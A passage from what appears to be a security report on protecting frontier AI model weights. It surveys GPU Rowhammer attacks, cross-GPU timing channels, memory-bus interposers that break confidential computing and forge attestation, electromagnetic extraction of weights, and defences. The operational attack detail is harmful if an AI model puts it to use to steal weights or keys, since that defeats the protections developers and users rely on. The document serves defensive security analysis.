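57,247² / (2 × 33.6 million) = 49 pairs

The team actually found 53. The same formula gives 0.002 pairs for GDDRHammer's 379 flips in four banks, so ECC would almost certainly have corrected every error.

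Lin, Qu and colleagues then turned ECC on and attacked the A6000 again. They recorded 94 double errors and one triple error. A double error makes the GPU shut down after about 10 milliseconds, but until then a running program can still use the corrupted data. Twenty-six of the double errors were in places where they could redirect a page table entry. This lets an attacker take over the host in less than a millisecond, but only if the IOMMU is off. The GPU did not report the triple error, and the researchers used it to gain root access even with the IOMMU on. They needed about four days to find usable flips and under two minutes for the final attack.

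The strongest result therefore depends on one triple error on one card. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* says the team got root access on all four cards with ECC on, but the team could test ECC only on the A6000, because the other three cards were rented and the cloud provider didn't let them turn it on. The A5000 would probably be easier to attack, as it had 306 double errors and two triple errors in the tests without ECC.

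An attacker can also use the double errors to keep a GPU out of service. On the A6000 they occurred about once an hour, and a cloud machine takes about 0.3 hours to recover:

0.3 / (1.02 + 0.3) = 0.23, or 23% of the time

That is about five and a half hours a day. After nine double errors in one bank, the card reports itself as defective and qualifies for replacement. The A6000 reached that threshold within 18 hours.

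NVIDIA learned of GPUThor in April 2026 and published a new notice on 21 August. According to OffSeq's *New GPUThor attack defeats NVIDIA ECC protection for root access*, NVIDIA recommends turning on ECC and the IOMMU, monitoring error reports and restricting untrusted programs. The researchers plan to release their code on 15 November, after which attackers will need much less expertise.

The following table compares the five attacks. In each case, the attacker starts with permission to run ordinary GPU programs and nothing more.

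| Attack | Card (all GDDR6) | Protection that was on | Result | NVIDIA's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | A6000 | None | Ruined a model's accuracy | Advised turning on ECC, July 2025 |
| GDDRHammer | A6000 | None | Read and wrote GPU and host memory | Existing advice on ECC applied |
| GeForge | RTX 3060, A6000 | None | Read and wrote GPU and host memory | Existing advice on ECC applied |
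| GPUBreach | A6000 | IOMMU | Copied weights and keys, root access on the host | Said it might update its notice |
| GPUThor | A6000 | ECC and IOMMU | Root access on the host | New notice, August 2026 |

### The evidence on data-centre memory

All of these attacks succeeded on GDDR6, but the accelerators that run the largest models use HBM. Holding Kimi K3's weights would take 30 A6000 cards, which use GDDR6. A state that wants a leading model will therefore usually find its weights in HBM, and nobody has publicly shown a Rowhammer attack on the HBM of a working data-centre GPU.

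Lin, Qu and colleagues tried GPUThor on an A30, a data-centre card with an older type of HBM, and found no bit flips. They also found none on several cards with GDDR memory, including the A10, L4 and L40, which are common in data centres. But they tested only one gigabyte of memory on each card, with patterns they had developed for the A4000 to A6000, so they can't tell whether the memory in these cards resists Rowhammer or only has a different form of target row refresh that needs a different pattern to get around it. They leave newer HBM and GDDR7 to future work.

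*GPU Memory Exploits*, the project page for GDDRHammer and GeForge, says the lack of flips may also be due to error correction inside the A100's and H100's memory chips, which probably repairs single flips before anyone can see them. It says patterns that flip several bits at once might still get through. NVIDIA also seems to consider this possible, since its first notice suggested that several GPU generations, including Hopper and Blackwell, may be affected.

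The published work therefore doesn't show that another tenant could steal a model from an H100 or B300 with Rowhammer, but it's only weak evidence that the most capable states couldn't. In little more than a year, a few small university teams raised the known number of flips in four banks of the A6000 from eight to 57,247. RAND's OC5 attackers would be years ahead of them, so a developer who expects such attackers shouldn't rely on HBM to resist Rowhammer until someone has tested it much more thoroughly.

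### Timing channels between tenants

When two programs share part of the machine, one sometimes has to wait for the other. A program can time these delays and use them as a side channel to learn about the other program. When two programs create delays on purpose to pass messages to each other, the delays are a *covert channel*.

Earlier research found timing channels in the caches, address-translation hardware and schedulers of shared GPUs, and in the links between GPUs. Cloud companies can avoid most of these by giving each tenant a separate GPU and not connecting the GPUs to each other. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026) showed that this isn't always enough, because separate GPUs in one server may share the host's memory.

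In one attack, a program on one GPU repeatedly reads its own data from host memory and times each read. The reads slow down when the victim's GPU sends data to host memory, because both GPUs use the same *memory controller*, the circuit that handles requests to memory. The attacker needs no administrator rights, no access to the victim's data and no contact with the victim's service.

The delay depends mainly on how many different pages of memory the victim uses, not on how much data it transfers. At 4 GB per second, a victim that kept reusing a small area had little effect on the timing of the attacker's reads, but one that spread the same traffic over a large area changed it by 80 nanoseconds. Song and colleagues attribute this to the IOMMU, which looks up each page's location in tables that are also in host memory. It caches only recent locations, so a victim that uses many pages causes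 many extra lookups. The effect disappeared when the researchers turned the IOMMU off and returned when they turned it back on, which makes their explanation likely, although they couldn't observe the lookups directly.

They used the channel to estimate the length of each answer from a language model on the other GPU, since longer answers keep the memory busy for longer. The rank correlation between their estimates and the true lengths was 0.99, where 1 is a perfect match. Because some models' refusals are much shorter than their answers, they could also detect whether the model had refused a request, with a balanced accuracy of up to 0.955, where guessing would give 0.5. A spy could therefore learn that somebody had just asked a forbidden question, but not what the question was.

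These results apply under limited conditions. The five models had between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters and ran in a mode that keeps part of the model's data in host memory, which creates steady traffic. With vLLM and LMCache, a more typical combination for a commercial service, the traffic came in short bursts and the attack found nothing useful. Even under favourable conditions, the attack failed on about a third of new victim processes. A large model that stays in HBM should produce less of this traffic.

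The covert channel carried 20 bits per second between two cooperating programs, with almost no errors. Suppose an attacker has planted a program that can read the model's weights or the key that encrypts them, but can't use the network. At this rate, a 256-bit key would take 13 seconds to send. Kimi K3's weights would take:

1.4 × 10¹² bytes × 8 / 20 = 5.6 × 10¹¹ seconds, or about 18,000 years

Channels this slow endanger keys and conversations but do not directly endanger weights. However, an attacker who steals the key and also has a copy of the encrypted weights can decrypt them.

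Some leaks between tenants come from leftover data rather than timing. In *LeftoverLocals* (2024), Sorensen and Khlaaf recovered a language model's responses from data left in a GPU's local memory. Clearing the memory between users prevents this, and NVIDIA's confidential mode does so at the end of a session.

### How well the defences work

ECC is still worth turning on. On the A6000, it lengthened a successful attack from about a minute to four days, and in that time the card records many corrected errors that an administrator can look for. But the card's error counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors, and triple errors don't trigger the process that retires damaged rows. ECC also slows cards with GDDR memory by up to 10% and uses about 6% of their memory. Lin, Yan and colleagues found two cloud providers that left ECC off by default. Stronger codes such as Chipkill could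 correct more errors at once, but they would need more memory and bandwidth.

*Refresh management* deals with the cause instead. The memory controller counts the activations in each bank and, when there are too many, gives the memory chip extra time to refresh the rows at risk. The GDDR6, HBM3 and DDR5 standards all include this feature, but products don't always use it. Hu and colleagues cite tests in which CPUs with DDR5 didn't. Some newer graphics cards seem to use it, which may be why GPUThor failed on them. The extra refreshes also cause delays that a program can measure, and researchers have used these delays to attack GPUs. A more precise method counts the activations of every row, so decoys no longer help the attacker. This method has to be built into the memory or its controller, so it can't protect cards that are already in use.

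The IOMMU stops GDDRHammer and GeForge from reaching the host, and there is little reason to leave it off in a server. It doesn't protect the GPU's own memory, so it wouldn't have kept GPUBreach from copying the weights. It also causes the delays that Song and colleagues measured. Turning it off to remove them would do more harm than good, because it would expose the host's whole memory to hide the length of some answers. A cloud company can instead put the two tenants on different memory controllers, which reduced the delay from hundreds of nanoseconds to less than one in the researchers' test.

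Fixes to the driver could block GPUBreach's route past the IOMMU. The driver would have to treat everything the GPU writes as untrusted and check it before use. GPUThor reused the same route in 2026, so the driver tested evidently still had the weakness. NVIDIA can fix such bugs without changing the hardware, but a driver fix doesn't stop the bits from flipping, and an attacker who controls the GPU's memory can look for another bug.

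Giving each tenant a whole machine prevents other tenants from using any of the timing channels described here or attacking that tenant's weights in GPU memory. NVIDIA's confidential mode already does part of this when it assigns whole GPUs to one virtual machine. The added cost is small for a developer with a valuable model, since a large model fills the server anyway.

A dedicated machine doesn't protect against programs the tenant runs itself. GPUBreach and GPUThor both used an ordinary program to gain root access on a single-tenant machine. At an AI company, that program could come from a dishonest employee, a tampered software library or an AI agent that writes and runs its own code. The company can keep such programs off the GPUs that hold its best weights, which is somewhat less convenient but needs no new hardware.

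## Attacks that read the memory bus

Renting a whole server keeps other tenants' programs away from the weights, but it doesn't stop a technician who can open the case. A server's CPU stores its data in removable memory modules. An attacker can put a small circuit board, called an *interposer*, between a module and its slot to record or change the signals on the *memory bus* between the CPU and the module. An accelerator's HBM has no slots, so these attacks target the host server's memory. They still endanger the accelerator, because the confidential virtual machine in that memory holds the GPU's session keys and usually decrypts the weights.

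The CPU encrypts everything a confidential virtual machine writes to memory, so an interposer picks up only ciphertext. An attacker can still do a lot with the ciphertext alone, as several attacks since 2025 have shown.

### The same data gives the same ciphertext

Server CPUs from Intel and AMD encrypt memory with AES-XTS or a close relative, AES-XEX. *TEE Anchor* (2026), a paper on defences against interposers, explains that these methods mix the data's physical address into the calculation:

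ciphertext = E(key, address, data)

The formula includes the address, so the same data encrypts to different ciphertext at different addresses. But nothing in the formula changes over time, so the encryption is *deterministic*, meaning that the same data at the same address gives the same ciphertext until the key changes.

Suppose a program stores a series of yes-or-no values. The table shows what an interposer might record. Its ciphertexts are shortened to two characters, but real ones each cover 16 bytes of data.

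| Write | Address | Value | Deterministic ciphertext | Ciphertext with a counter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1000 | yes | 7C | 3F |
| 2 | 1000 | no | 19 | A8 |
| 3 | 1000 | no | 19 | D1 |
| 4 | 1000 | yes | 7C | 62 |
| 5 | 2000 | yes | E4 | 0B |

With deterministic encryption, the observer can tell that writes 1 and 4 stored one value and that writes 2 and 3 stored the other. If the observer knows that the program always starts with "yes", they can read all four values without the key. The fifth value stays secret until the observer learns something about address 2000.

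The last column comes from a method that also uses a counter, which goes up with every write:

ciphertext = E(key, address, counter, data)

Intel's original SGX, a TEE for programs on personal computers, varied its encryption on every write so that no ciphertext repeated. It also protected against the replay of old ciphertexts. Intel gave up both protections when it moved SGX to servers. *TEE.fail*, a conference poster by Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) about their attack, explains that the change raised the amount of memory SGX could encrypt from 512 megabytes to 1 TB.

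A rough calculation shows why counters are hard to keep at that size. Suppose each 64-byte block of memory needs an 8-byte counter and an 8-byte tag to detect changes:

10¹² bytes / 64 × 16 = 2.5 × 10¹¹ bytes, or 250 GB

That is a quarter of the memory, far too much to store inside the CPU, so the counters have to go into the same exposed memory, where an attacker could restore old counters along with the old data. To prevent this, the CPU can protect the counters with a tree of further counters and keep only the top of the tree on the chip. If each counter block covers eight blocks below it, 1 TB needs about 12 levels, compared with eight for 512 megabytes. One read from memory can then require many more, although a cache avoids most of them. AI servers need memory bandwidth as well as capacity, so the remaining extra reads can slow them down.

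### From repeated ciphertexts to a private key

An observer who can only recognise repeated ciphertexts would learn little from a file of weights. A 16-byte block holds 32 of Kimi K3's four-bit weights. These have 2¹²⁸ possible combinations, too many for anyone to build a dictionary of the ciphertexts. The same is true of a random encryption key that the program stores whole. Signing keys are easier to attack, because programs process them in small pieces.

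An elliptic-curve signature uses a private key d and a new secret number k. Part of the published signature is:

s = (h + r × d) / k (mod n)

Here h comes from the hash of the message, r is the other part of the signature, and n is a public constant. Anyone who learns k for a single signature can rearrange the formula to get the private key:

d = (s × k − h) / r (mod n)

To calculate a signature, the program splits k into pieces and looks each one up in a small table. With four-bit pieces, for example, the table has 16 entries, and a 256-bit k has 64 pieces. Careful programmers make every lookup take the same time so that timing doesn't reveal k, but the program still writes the results to memory. An attacker with an interposer can match the ciphertexts of those results to the table entries and recover k piece by piece. Chuang and colleagues needed only one signing operation to recover an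 Intel attestation key.

### Three interposers in 2025

In 2019 Lee, Jung and colleagues used the unencrypted addresses on the memory bus to follow which parts of memory a protected program was using (*An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*). Chuang and colleagues cite that paper for a set-up cost of about $170,000, much more than the attacks of 2025 cost.

| Attack | Memory | Systems | Cost of equipment | What the interposer does | Result |
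|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under €50 | Redirects addresses | Read and wrote SGX memory, replayed SEV-SNP memory |
| WireTap | DDR4 | Intel SGX | Up to about $1,000 | Records traffic | Extracted attestation keys |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under $1,000 | Records traffic | Extracted attestation keys (Intel) and signing keys (AMD) |

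Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, uses an interposer that behaves like a plain connector while the server starts, so it passes the CPU's checks. The attacker later switches it so that two addresses lead to the same place in memory, and can then use one address to capture or replace ciphertext that belongs to the other. Intel and AMD had already released software fixes for BadRAM, a 2024 attack by the same Leuven team, but KU Leuven says Battering RAM shows that the underlying hardware is still exposed.

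WireTap, an attack developed at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, reads traffic on the memory bus without altering it. The team recorded the encrypted traffic with a logic analyser, an instrument that captures digital signals, according to the test equipment maker Keysight (2025). The researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that the stolen keys let an attacker "masquerade as genuine SGX hardware" while running the code unprotected.

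Both attacks worked on DDR4, which newer servers no longer use. Among Intel processors, they affected third-generation Xeons. TEE.fail extended WireTap to DDR5, and so to the CPUs that usually accompany current accelerators. Chuang and colleagues tested fifth-generation Intel Xeon and AMD Zen 5 processors, using second-hand equipment that a hobbyist could buy. The Intel machine was fully up to date by Intel's attestation standards.

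TEE.fail also requires control of the host's operating system. Intel's servers need at least eight memory modules, or 16 channels, to run SGX and TDX, but the interposer can watch only one channel. The researchers used the operating system to route the secret data through that channel and to pause the protected program at the right moments. A cloud provider could do this, and so could a state that had broken into the host and had someone in the building, but a technician with no access to the software could not. The physical part is quick, and *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) includes a description of TEE.fail as a three-minute attack.

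On the AMD machine, the team attacked ciphertext hiding, which stops the hypervisor from reading a virtual machine's encrypted memory. AMD had added this feature because software could also exploit repeated ciphertexts. It blocks requests that go through the CPU, but an interposer reads the memory bus directly. Chuang and colleagues recovered signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, running inside a confidential virtual machine.

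### A genuine GPU report from another machine

With the stolen Intel key, the researchers also defeated NVIDIA's attestation without attacking a GPU. A customer who wants to use a confidential GPU relies on two signed reports, one from the CPU and one from the GPU. The CPU's report describes the virtual machine. The GPU's report describes the GPU and includes the customer's random number, but it doesn't identify the virtual machine that the GPU is working for.

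The CPU and GPU reports are not tied to each other. This is usually safe, because the verifier inside the virtual machine requests the report from its own GPU, and the CPU's report is the evidence that the verifier is genuine. But an attacker with Intel's key can sign a CPU report for an unprotected virtual machine, then forward the customer's random number to a genuine GPU in another computer and present that GPU's report as local. Every signature is valid, even though the two reports describe unrelated machines.

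Chuang and colleagues demonstrated this on dstack, software from Phala (the company where Yin and Wang work) for running programs inside TDX. They presented a GPU report from a different computer as their own. A tool for hosting programming notebooks and a front end for a language model then passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without any TEE. A user of the language model would have seen the attestation pass even though the operator could read every conversation.

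Binding the CPU's and GPU's reports together would let customers detect a report borrowed from an unrelated machine. The GPU could include a fingerprint of the virtual machine's public key in its signed report, and the CPU's report could identify the GPU. But binding wouldn't protect the weights if the attacker can still forge the CPU's report. A false virtual machine would usually receive the key to the weights and could decrypt them before any GPU is involved. The attacker could also connect the false machine to a real GPU, which would accept it as the legitimate controller. This is another reason for the independence from the CPU that Thiergart and colleagues ask for.

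### One stolen key and many machines

An attestation key taken from one CPU works on any computer. The customer sees only a signature and a certificate, and neither shows whether the key is still inside the chip. Chuang and colleagues could therefore use hardware with no TEE to sign any report. A forged report can contain the correct hash of the developer's approved program, because that hash isn't secret.

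A state could buy a server with the right CPU and extract the CPU's key in its own laboratory, without going near the developer's data centre. Guards there don't help if the developer's key service sends the key that decrypts the weights to any machine with a valid Intel report. The attacker would still need to reach the service over the network and pass any other checks, such as a login. Intel can revoke a key it knows is stolen, but a spy agency would keep the theft quiet.

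Developers can reduce this risk by keeping a list of the individual CPUs they own and refusing all others. An attacker then can't use a key from a purchased server and has to reach a machine on the list. Chuang and colleagues recommend such lists, and some blockchain projects have begun to introduce them.

Attackers can also steal an application's own secrets without attacking attestation. TEE.fail did this to Secret Network, a blockchain whose participants all share one master key inside SGX. The attack recovered one participant's private key directly from memory and used it to obtain the master key, which exposed the whole network's confidential data. An AI company that gives every server the same long-lived private key for receiving weights would have a similar weakness.

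### "Out of scope"

Intel and AMD accept that the attacks work but don't treat them as flaws they have to fix. In its announcement *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel confirms that the method works on its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors, and repeats that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no mitigations, for the same reason. SecurityWeek reports that after Battering RAM, Intel said a memory encryption feature in some Xeon processors can give additional protection, and urged customers to secure their machines physically.

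NVIDIA's position is less well documented. Wombatech (2025) reports that all three chipmakers exclude physical attacks from the threat models of their TEEs, but it is unclear whether NVIDIA regards using a borrowed GPU report as a physical attack. The interposer is physical, but NVIDIA designed its attestation without a link between the GPU and the virtual machine, and could change that design.

The exclusion is reasonable for a developer that runs its own guarded building, where few people can touch the servers, cameras can watch them, and staff can inspect the memory slots. An intruder needs to get past these protections and also take over the host's software. The building provides the physical protection that the chip lacks, and the TEE is a second layer of defence against intruders on the network. The developer still needs a list of approved CPUs, for the reason given above.

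The same exclusion is hard to defend when the customer is worried about the cloud provider. The provider owns the building, employs the technicians and controls the host's software, so it already meets every precondition for TEE.fail. Yet protection from the provider is a large part of confidential computing's appeal. A customer who accepts the chipmakers' terms has to trust the provider not to open the server, and the attestation report doesn't show whether it has.

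States make this worse because they can pressure a provider. The people who might get the necessary access include rogue technicians and contractors, anyone who handles the machine in transit, and authorities who compel access by law (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, *DDRop*, 2026). A developer that rents servers abroad therefore has to consider the host country's government as well as the company. For an attacker with a budget of $1 billion, an interposer's small size and quick installation matter more than its low price, because they make the visit easier to hide.

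### Making writes disappear

In September 2026, De Meulemeester and colleagues published DDRop, a compact DDR5 interposer board that runs at full speed and takes minutes to install. Earlier DDR5 interposers needed bulky instruments and a slower memory bus, which an administrator might notice. With DDRop, the attacker needs physical access only once, to install the board, and does everything else through software. The parts cost $159 per device in a batch of ten, not counting research and assembly.

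DDRop works by making the memory module discard selected writes without informing the CPU, rather than by recognising ciphertexts. The old ciphertext stays in place and decrypts correctly when the CPU reads it back. The CPU can't detect that the data is out of date because server TEEs don't guarantee *freshness*, the property that a read returns the latest value written.

On Intel TDX, the team used this against the page tables that control which memory a virtual machine can reach. Intel's trusted firmware clears each new table before use. If DDRop drops those writes, the table keeps contents that the attacker prepared earlier, and the attacker's own virtual machine gains access to any physical address. The researchers then did two things of interest to someone who wants a model:

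- They switched another customer's virtual machine into debug mode, which allowed the hypervisor to copy its memory unencrypted. Each attempt had a 50% chance of success. Afterwards they restored the original data, and the victim's attestation still looked normal.
- They replaced the launch measurement of their own virtual machine with that of a trusted one. The CPU then signed a false report with its genuine key, so they had no need to steal the key.

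TDX's optional cryptographic integrity mode adds a short tag to each block of memory. It prevents the first attack but not the second, because the attacker's virtual machine uses its own encryption key and can write valid data to itself. Customers should still ask for this mode, since the default one leaves other tenants' memory open. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) calls DDRop the first attack to use an interposer to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system.

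DDRop has a more limited effect on AMD's SEV-SNP, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*. Intel and AMD again placed the attack outside their threat models.

DDRop also rules out a simpler fix, which is to store a new random number with each block instead of maintaining a tree of counters. The random numbers would hide repeated ciphertext and so defeat WireTap and TEE.fail. But if an attacker drops a write, the old number stays in memory next to the old data, and the two still match. Only a check against a value stored inside the CPU can detect the dropped write.

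### Forged reports without opening the server

Some 2026 attacks forge attestation reports with software alone, so the argument about physical access doesn't apply to them. When an AMD server starts, a security processor inside the CPU sets up a table that records which virtual machine owns each page of memory. Researchers at ETH Zurich found that the motherboard's firmware, which a cloud provider controls, could reroute the writes that set up this table so that they were lost, while the security processor still reported success. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* says the attack succeeded every time on Zen 5 processors, gave the host access to the virtual machines' memory, and let it forge their attestation reports.

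Fabricked is similar in principle to DDRop, since both suppress the writes that should put a protective table into a safe state. The response to Fabricked was different, with AMD treating it as a vulnerability and issuing firmware updates for Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5.

After those updates, in September 2026, XCA's *Mior* described another software attack on the same routing system. The attack redirects the security processor's reads and writes to a device that the attacker controls. The device returns the expected responses, so the start-up checks pass even though the table in memory is never set up. A malicious hypervisor can again read virtual machines and forge reports.

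A third attack is harder to fix. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) used software to extract the secret seed from AMD's EPYC Milan (Zen 3) processors, which calculate their attestation keys from that seed and the firmware version. Someone who has the seed can calculate the key for any version, including one that fixes the flaw, and sign reports that make the machine appear fully updated. The seed is in the chip's fuses, so an update can't replace it. Developers who use Milan servers should assume that the operator could have extracted the seed before the update, and should keep valuable keys off those servers unless they trust the operator without attestation.

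Until the manufacturer patches them, these attacks are probably more useful to a state than an interposer, because one intrusion into a cloud company's management software could expose many servers at once. Interposer attacks last longer because the manufacturer can't block them with an update.

### Checking the building as well as the chip

Intel told Chuang and colleagues that no microcode update can change the memory encryption in its current CPUs. A complete fix needs new hardware, and *TEE Anchor* calls waiting for it unrealistic. Meanwhile, programmers can mix random data into secret values before writing them to memory, so that equal values no longer give equal ciphertexts. This helps only the programs they rewrite, and it doesn't stop DDRop.

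Most available remedies add evidence of a machine's location. Chuang and colleagues report that several TEE services have started to verify that a server is in a recognised cloud company's data centre rather than in the home of someone with an interposer. *TEE Anchor* proposes that organisations endorse TEEs. Such checks defend well against outsiders who pass off their own server as a reputable provider's, which is the main danger on open blockchain networks.

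They offer much less to a developer that distrusts the provider, because the provider's own building passes the check. That developer can move the model to a building it controls, or wait for accelerators that keep the weights' key away from the CPU. To get the weights from such an accelerator, an attacker would have to open its package rather than tap a memory slot.

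## Attacks on the chip itself and protection against tampering

If an accelerator keeps the weights' encryption key away from the CPU, an attacker with physical access has to attack the accelerator itself. They can measure the running chip's emissions, disturb it to cause errors they can exploit, or open the package and probe the circuits. Researchers have done all of this to small devices, and banks have long defended against it by keeping their keys in sealed boxes. Although an accelerator that draws around a kilowatt is harder to attack than a small device, it is also much harder to seal.

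### How power and emissions depend on the data

A chip keeps the numbers it is working on in registers, small memory cells beside the arithmetic units. A register draws very little current except when its bits change. The current creates an electromagnetic field, which a small coil above the chip can pick up. The current and the field therefore both rise with the number of bits that change at that moment.

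Suppose a register holds 0. The chip multiplies a secret weight by an input that the attacker knows and stores the product there. The number of bits that change is the number of 1s in the product's binary form:

| Secret weight | Input 3 | Input 5 | Input 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 (1001) | 4 (1111) | 2 (10010) |
| 5 | 4 (1111) | 3 (11001) | 4 (11110) |
| 7 | 3 (10101) | 3 (100011) | 3 (101010) |

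If the signal is weak, then strong, then weak again, the weight is 3. In practice, noise from the rest of the chip hides most of this signal, so the attacker records many runs with different inputs and picks the weight whose predicted signal correlates best with the recordings, called *traces*. Averaging n traces reduces random noise by a factor of √n, so a signal ten times weaker relative to the noise needs about a hundred times as many traces.

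Each layer of a model produces a block of activity with its own length and strength, so an attacker can often work out the model's structure without knowing its weights.

### What researchers have recovered

*Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (2021) recovered details of neural networks' structure from the magnetic emissions of a GPU. Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025), in *TPUXtract*, did the same for Google's Edge TPU, a small low-power chip for devices such as cameras. They recovered each layer's type, size, filter settings and activation function, with a reported accuracy of 99.91%. These settings describe the network's architecture and do not include its weights.

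In *BarraCUDA* (2023), Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues became the first to extract exact weights from a GPU in this way. They held a probe over the chips of two NVIDIA Jetson boards, small computers for robots and drones, while the boards ran EfficientNet-B0, an image-recognition network with about 5.3 million parameters. On the older board, they recovered 9,564 parameters from the first two layers. Recording the traces took ten days, and the analysis took about six minutes per weight.

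*Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) attacked the tensor cores, which do most of the matrix arithmetic in language models. Tensor cores multiply one weight by several inputs at once. Earlier attacks treated all but one of these multiplications as noise, while *Kraken* added up the predicted signals for the whole group. The paper gives the average number of traces per weight as 300,000 in one sentence and 100,000 in another. In one example, combining three moments when the chip used the same weight reduced the number to about 10,000.

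*Kraken* also tested an antenna placed one metre from an RTX 4090, a powerful desktop graphics card, with a sheet of glass in between. The card was running Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model. The test assumed that the attacker already knew seven of the eight weights in a group and had to find the last one among 5,106 candidates. In the three groups tested, the correct value ranked first, fifth and twelfth.

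| Experiment | Device | Recovered | Traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| *TPUXtract* | Google Edge TPU | Layer settings, no weights | – |
| *BarraCUDA* | Jetson Nano | 9,564 parameters of about 5.3 million | Up to 20 million |
| *BarraCUDA* | Jetson Orin Nano | 316 parameters of about 5.3 million | Up to 3 million |
| *Kraken* | Jetson Orin Nano | All 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer network | 100,000 or 300,000 on average |
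| *Kraken* | RTX 4090, at one metre | One weight of three, with its neighbours known | 2 million |

### From a Jetson to a data-centre GPU

None of these experiments recovered a whole network of practical size, and none used a data-centre GPU. Kimi K3 has about 300 million times as many weights as the *BarraCUDA* team extracted. At six minutes per weight, the analysis alone would take one machine:

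- EfficientNet-B0: 5.3 million × 6 minutes = 60 years
- Kimi K3: 2.8 trillion × 6 minutes = 32 million years

The work divides easily among machines, so a thousand of them could finish extracting EfficientNet-B0 in 22 days. Horvath and colleagues therefore consider a full extraction beyond their own resources but within a state's. Extracting Kimi K3 would take a million machines 32 years. This estimate is rough, because a four-bit weight has only 16 possible values, which shortens the search, while tensor cores combine several weights into each result, which lengthens it.

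Taking the measurements may be harder than analyzing them. The Jetson Orin Nano has eight streaming multiprocessors (NVIDIA's term for its processor blocks), and an H100 has 132. A large model keeps all 132 busy, so the attacker would need many probes. The Jetson's silicon is also exposed, whereas a server GPU's is covered by a cooling plate, and the GPU overheats and shuts down without cooling.

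The attacker also has less control over the inputs. The attacks on 8-bit weights set most inputs to zero so that each result depended on a single weight. A language model turns every token into a fixed list of numbers before the first layer, so the attacker can't feed it zeros. And Kimi K3 uses only a small part of its weights for each token, so the attacker would have to find prompts that use all the others.

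The research is also lopsided. In *SoK*, a survey of model theft from hardware, Potluri and Koushanfar found that 64% of published attacks and defences concern devices that calculate one step at a time, although real accelerators work in parallel. In *Leaking at the Edge*, Pankner, Gnad and colleagues recovered a model's inputs from an Edge TPU. They describe hardware attacks of this kind as infeasible in data centres because outsiders can't get at the machines, but that reasoning fails if the attacker runs the data centre.

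Copying a frontier model weight by weight from its emissions therefore looks out of reach for now, probably even for a state. There are two exceptions. Many companies adapt an open model by training a small set of extra weights, a method called LoRA, and a thief who already has the open model needs only those. The other exception is the key that decrypts the weights. At certain steps, the AES cipher handles a key one byte at a time, so an attacker can test each byte separately:

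32 bytes × 256 possible values = 8,192 candidates

Since the 1990s, attackers have extracted keys by taking measurements from chips, starting with smartcards. A state would gain much more from a few weeks of measuring an accelerator's encryption circuits than from years of measuring its tensor cores.

### Making a chip fail usefully

The logic between two registers has to finish before the chip's next clock tick. If an attacker shortens one clock cycle, or briefly lowers the supply voltage, which slows the logic, a register may store an unfinished result. Electromagnetic pulses and lasers can change bits directly, and a laser can hit one small part of the chip.

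Neural networks tolerate random errors fairly well. Lee and colleagues cite an attack in which 10 to 20 flipped bits reduced a network to random guessing, but the attacker had to know the weights to choose the right bits. Random faults need to be more frequent to do as much damage. In another experiment, glitches in 0.1% of clock cycles significantly reduced a network's accuracy. An attacker can also work out a network's parameters by comparing correct and faulty results, so fault attacks can help steal a model as well as sabotage it.

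As with emissions, the security circuits are the better target, because one well-timed fault can make a chip accept firmware it should reject. In *One Glitch to Rule Them All* (2021), Buhren, Jacob and colleagues at the Technical University of Berlin did this to AMD's server CPUs. They used voltage glitches to run their own code on the security processor of the first three Zen generations, and extracted keys that let them forge attestation reports. These were full-size data-centre chips, so the result is better evidence about accelerators than the Jetson experiments are. No similar public attack on the security processor of a current data-centre GPU is known, but the method is not specific to CPUs.

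### Opening the package

To read a chip's wires directly, an attacker removes the packaging and places microscopic needles on the metal lines, a technique called *microprobing*. They can also grind the chip away layer by layer and photograph each one, which destroys the chip but, according to Lee and colleagues, has been enough to recover an entire design.

Weights are a poor target for either method. They disappear soon after the power goes off, so the attacker has to probe a chip that is running and cooled. In a data-centre GPU, the lines to the HBM run underneath the chips. Each HBM3 stack has 1,024 data lines, so a needle on one would pick up about a thousandth of that stack's traffic.

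Secrets stored in fuses remain when the chip is off, so a laboratory can take its time, ruin several chips while practising, and still extract a working identity key. With that key it can pose as a genuine accelerator to get the weights, as Chuang and colleagues posed as a genuine Intel CPU. Infrared light helps with the first steps of the attack because silicon is transparent to it. *Kraken* used an infrared image to find the right spot for the probe without damaging the chip.

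### Masking and hiding

*Masking* splits each secret number into random parts so that no single part says anything about it. A chip could split a weight w into a random number a and the remainder b, and multiply each by the input x:

w = a + b
x × w = x × a + x × b

The chip picks a new value for a each time, so the signal from either multiplication no longer depends on w alone. An attacker has to combine the signals from both, which takes many more traces.

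Splitting each weight into two parts at least doubles the number of multiplications. If the input is secret too, the chip has to split it as well, and one multiplication becomes four. Each weight also needs a fresh random number. For a single request to Kimi K3, that would be about 52 GB of random data per token, as much as the weights themselves. Splitting is exact for whole numbers, but rounding makes it inexact for floating-point numbers. Some steps, such as replacing negative values with zero, need both parts together, so they require special circuits. Vendors are unlikely to sell an accelerator that loses at least half its speed to defend against an attack that hasn't worked on it.

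*Hiding* makes the signal harder to find without changing the mathematics. A chip can add noise or shuffle the order of its operations, though shuffling is poorly suited to hardware that does thousands of operations at once. *No TPU Left Behind* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that works on an unmodified Edge TPU. Several versions of every layer are trained, all about equally accurate, and the one that counts is chosen at random each time. In most of the network, this pushed the leakage below the usual detection threshold, and accuracy changed by less than 1%.

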